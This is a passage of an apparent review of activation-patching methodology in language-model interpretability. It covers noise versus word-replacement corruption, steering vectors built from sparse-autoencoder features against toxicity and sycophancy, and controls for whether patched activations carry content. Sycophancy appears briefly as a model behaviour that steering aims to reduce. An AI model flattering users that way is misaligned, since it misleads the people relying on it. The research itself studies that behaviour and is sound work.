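| Qwen, contents swapped | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The values near zero are weak evidence about what the single direction is tied to. Wong and colleagues conclude that it is tied to the letter, since it transfers well only when they match by letter. A simpler explanation is that "White" is the right option in both prompts, so its score on this direction should be about the same in both runs, and copying the score changes little. Matching by letter copies the score of a right option onto a wrong one, so the patch does change the score.

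The whole activation carries more than that score, and it transfers differently in the two models. With the contents swapped, matching by letter restored most of the effect in Qwen (0.91) but little in Llama (0.18). All these figures use only the logit of the original answer's letter, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters would also score well.

### Noise instead of a second prompt

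In an older form of patching, the researcher corrupts the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, such as "The Eiffel Tower", instead of using a second prompt. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method to replacing the words with similar ones of the same length, and the two methods gave different results about which parts of the same model mattered.

They tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with replaced words. The result with noise is in line with an earlier, influential claim that MLPs in the early to middle layers recall facts. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

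Restoring several layers together also made the peak look sharper. With noise, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak around layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda also found different attention heads in GPT-2 small with the two methods. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads from the known name-prediction circuit they found with each method when they measured changes in probability.

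| Type of head | Words replaced | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Heads that detect a repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Heads that steer attention away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Heads that work against the right name | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. When logit difference was the metric, the counts differed only for the heads that detect a repeated name.

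Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal states, because the model never saw such embeddings in training. They call their evidence tentative. On normal prompts, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention. Replacing a word kept this pattern but moved the attention to the other name. With noise, the heads gave one name 26% and the other 21%. But noise in place of the second "John" also removes the clue to which name is repeated, so dividing attention between the names could be a normal response to missing information.

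Another test is harder to explain that way. Restoring the clean state of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name should supply the missing information. This fully restored the logit difference when words had been replaced (1.04 on the normalised scale), but restored only about half of it when noise had been added (0.49). The name movers' attention also stayed abnormal in the noised run, so something else in that run must have interfered.

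These tests used names in GPT-2 small, so they don't establish that abnormal states caused the layer-16 peak in GPT-2 XL. Replacing one landmark with another also leaves the model with a landmark, while noise can remove even that information, so part of the larger peak under noise might come from the model recognising what kind of thing the subject is. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing words gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacing words where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then ordinary text and should keep the model in its normal states. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the results of adding noise depend heavily on its strength, and slightly less noise than the original study used can leave the right answer intact.

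### Changing only the contrast text

Methods that compare whole sets of texts have a similar weakness. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, look for features of a sparse autoencoder that respond to an unwanted behaviour, so that they can steer the model away from it. They don't use patching to find these features. They connect two features in different layers if both are active on the same text and their directions are similar. Each connection then gets a score:

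score = share of target texts with the connection − share of contrast texts with it

The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring connections and averages the directions of their features into one steering vector per layer. The researchers varied the contrast texts in Gemma 2 2B while keeping the target texts fixed. Edge overlap in the table is calculated as in the previous section. Vector similarity is the cosine similarity to the original steering vectors, and the reduction is how much steering lowered the average score for the behaviour.

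| Behaviour and contrast text | Edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity, new sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity, Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity, general web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy, original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy, new sample of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
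| Sycophancy, Wikipedia | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy, general web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using general web text changed nearly all the connections, but the steering vectors remained related and still worked. A list of connections from one contrast set would therefore be a poor description of "the toxicity circuit", even though the direction derived from it is fairly stable. Averaging many features helps stabilize the direction, because different features can point in similar directions. The vectors are still far from identical, since a cosine similarity of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

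For sycophancy, the method failed completely with both kinds of unrelated text. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format, because only the target texts are multiple-choice questions. If a connection for lettered options occurs in every target text and no Wikipedia text, it would score 1.0. A connection for agreeing with the user that occurs in 60% of target texts and 20% of Wikipedia texts would score 0.4, so connections for the format can fill all 30 places.

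The sycophancy result evidently depends on which contrast texts the researcher draws, as well as on their format. A new sample of the same kind of contrast texts also lowered the reduction, from 0.070 to 0.014, and the researchers treat reductions below 0.02 as noise. The method does not fail with every new sample, however. When they redrew both the target and contrast texts, the reduction averaged 0.073.

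### Why a restored answer is not enough

Even with a well-chosen comparison prompt, a successful patch has two possible explanations. The clean activation may have supplied information the corrupted run lacked, or the patch may have disrupted whatever was producing the wrong answer, in which case the content of the activation hardly matters.

*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) studies this with math problems that a model solves correctly unless the prompt contains misleading material, such as a riddle or wrongly solved examples. The patch replaces one layer's activation while the model generates its first token, and the model then continues normally. The patch succeeds if the final answer is right.

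Tai proves that results from clean activations alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The argument imagines two models:

1. In both models, inserting the clean activation restores the right answer on 45% of problems. Their results also agree at every other layer.
2. In the first model, a random vector also restores it on 45% of problems. In the second, a random vector never does.
3. A researcher who inserts only clean activations gets the same data from both models, so any rule for interpreting that data must give the same verdict on both.
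4. The content matters in the second model but not in the first, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

Choosing the verdict at random doesn't help much, since it would still be wrong at least half the time for one of the two models. Testing more problems, testing more layers or finding a sharper peak can't settle the question either, because the two imaginary models would produce the same results. To tell them apart, the researcher has to insert something other than the clean activation.

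Tai did so at layers chosen in advance using separate problems. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems on which each source restored the right answer. Without a patch the figure is zero, because the test includes only problems that the misleading prompt made the model get wrong.

| Model and misleading material | Clean | Random vector | Zeros | Clean, from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
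| Llama 3 8B, riddle | 45 | 42 | 31 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, riddle | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong examples | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |

With the riddle, random vectors worked about as well as clean activations in both models, though the 95% intervals are consistent with clean activations doing up to 12 percentage points better in Llama and 11 in Qwen. The problem was still in the prompt, and the models could solve it, so disrupting the riddle's effect may have been enough. Zeros did worse than random vectors of normal scale, so the size of the inserted vector seems to matter.

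With the wrong examples, the clean activation had an advantage of 18 points over random vectors, with an interval from 8 to 28. Its content therefore probably contributed, although this test used only one set of random vectors. Tai had set a margin of 25 points for calling such an advantage strong, and the estimate is 7 points below it. By Tai's bound, a sufficient number of problems to tell which side of the margin the true value is on is

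n = 2 × ln(2 / error rate) / distance²

With an error rate of 15% and a distance of 0.07, this gives about 1,060 problems, so 100 may be too few to tell whether the advantage is strong.

A clean activation's advantage may come from something general, such as a state in which the model starts solving a problem normally, rather than from the solution to that particular problem. In a smaller test on 31 of the Qwen riddle problems, one fixed activation from a different problem restored the answer on 55%, compared with 61% for each problem's own clean activation.

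### What each control can rule out

Researchers use several controls for the source of a patch, and each tests a different premise.

| Control | Premise it tests | Still possible if the control gives the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | The patch changed the answer | Any disturbance would have changed it |
| Self-patch (the run's own activation, copied back) | The code changes nothing by itself | Any disturbance would have changed the answer |
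| Random vector of the same size | The content matters | Any real activation would have worked |
| Activation from another item | The activation must fit this item | Only the word at that position matters, or the other activation does harm |
| Same task, different tokens | The effect doesn't depend on shared tokens | It depends on a shared format |
| Random heads | The chosen heads matter more than others | Other content in the chosen heads would have worked |

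A self-patch is not the same as what Tai calls "self-clean", which is an activation from the clean run of the same problem.

An activation from another item is a more realistic control than a random vector, but it carries information of its own. In the last row of Tai's results, real activations from the wrong layer restored the answer on only 12% of problems, far fewer than random vectors did. A real activation can lead the model away from the right answer, which makes the matching activation look better by comparison.

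*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses prompts that redefine a familiar word, as in "In this game, small means big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". The familiar meaning favours "tiny", but the correct answer is now "big". A neutral version replaces "small" with a word that has few associations, and the model then favours "big" more strongly.

Wang copied activations from the neutral run at three positions: the defined word, its new meaning ("big") and the word in the question. With the neutral run as the clean run, the normalised effect was 0.92 to 1.06 in five small models. Wang then replaced the activation at "big" with one from another item, such as the activation at "cold" in "hot means cold", and kept the other two. The result got worse in all 142 cases. The table also gives the score from patching only the defined word and the word in the question.

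| Model | Position of "big" not patched | Same item's activation | Another item's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat version | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

Most of the large gap between the last two columns comes from the other item's activation making the result worse. Compared with not patching this position, the right activation adds only about 0.1 to 0.4, while the other item's activation subtracts 1.2 to 5.2. The other item's activation lowered the logits of both "big" and "tiny", and it lowered "big" much more than the right activation did.

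The other items also usually have a different word at this position. An activation from "cold" may fail only because it encodes "cold", regardless of the rest of its sentence. Wang points out that testing whether the context matters would require an activation from the same word in another item, such as "big" in "tiny means big".

The high score from the other two positions also warrants caution. These positions hold the only words that differ between the prompts, and in three of the models Wang patched them at layer 2 or 3. Patching that early is close to replacing the words themselves.

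### Different tokens and random heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) combines several of these controls. The models receive patterns of three arbitrary tokens and must complete the last pattern. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Wessel saved the outputs of selected attention heads from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with one example or none. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the rule ABA.

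| Patch | Gemma 2 2B, no examples | Gemma 2 2B, one example | Llama 3.1 8B, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16.5 | 59.5 |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 0.5 | 9 | 66.5 |
| Induction heads, same tokens | 31 | 70.5 | 83 |
| Induction heads, different tokens | 23 | 54 | 83 |
| All circuit heads, same tokens | 56 | 87.5 | 94.5 |

Patching random heads lowered accuracy in Gemma but raised it by 7 points in Llama, so the unpatched run is not always the right baseline for a patch that changes many heads at once. Patching the circuit heads still worked much better than patching random ones in all three columns.

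When the two prompts end with the same tokens, the source run has already worked out the answer, and the patch might simply copy it. Using different tokens excludes this, because the answer in the source run doesn't occur in the target prompt. In Gemma with one example, the induction heads kept 69% of their effect:

(54 − 16.5) / (70.5 − 16.5) = 0.69

In Llama they kept all of it, which is good evidence that these heads don't just pass on a particular token. But Wessel reports this control only for the induction heads, so copying could still account for part of the effect of patching all circuit heads.

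The control with different tokens doesn't by itself show that the heads carry the rule. Ten examples of either rule might produce a general signal to repeat one of the two tokens just seen, and with no examples in the target prompt, such a signal could raise accuracy on both rules. Wessel inserted activations from ABA and ABB prompts into the same unfinished pattern, and the model tended to complete it by whichever rule the source followed. But these sources ended with the same tokens as the target, so the two sources differed in their answers as well as their rules. An experiment could separate these possibilities by combining the two controls. It would insert activations from ABA and ABB sources, with tokens different from the target's, into the same prompt and count how often the answer follows the source's rule.

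Wessel raised Gemma's accuracy without examples from 1% to 86% on ABA, and from 11% to 89% on ABB, by adding a vector built from the circuit heads' average outputs. Random vectors of the same length gave 0% and 0.5%. This is the opposite of Tai's result with the riddle, and the difference may be due to the target prompts. Tai's prompts still contained a problem that the model could solve, so disrupting the wrong answer could be enough. A prompt with no examples doesn't indicate the rule, so the inserted vector has to supply it.
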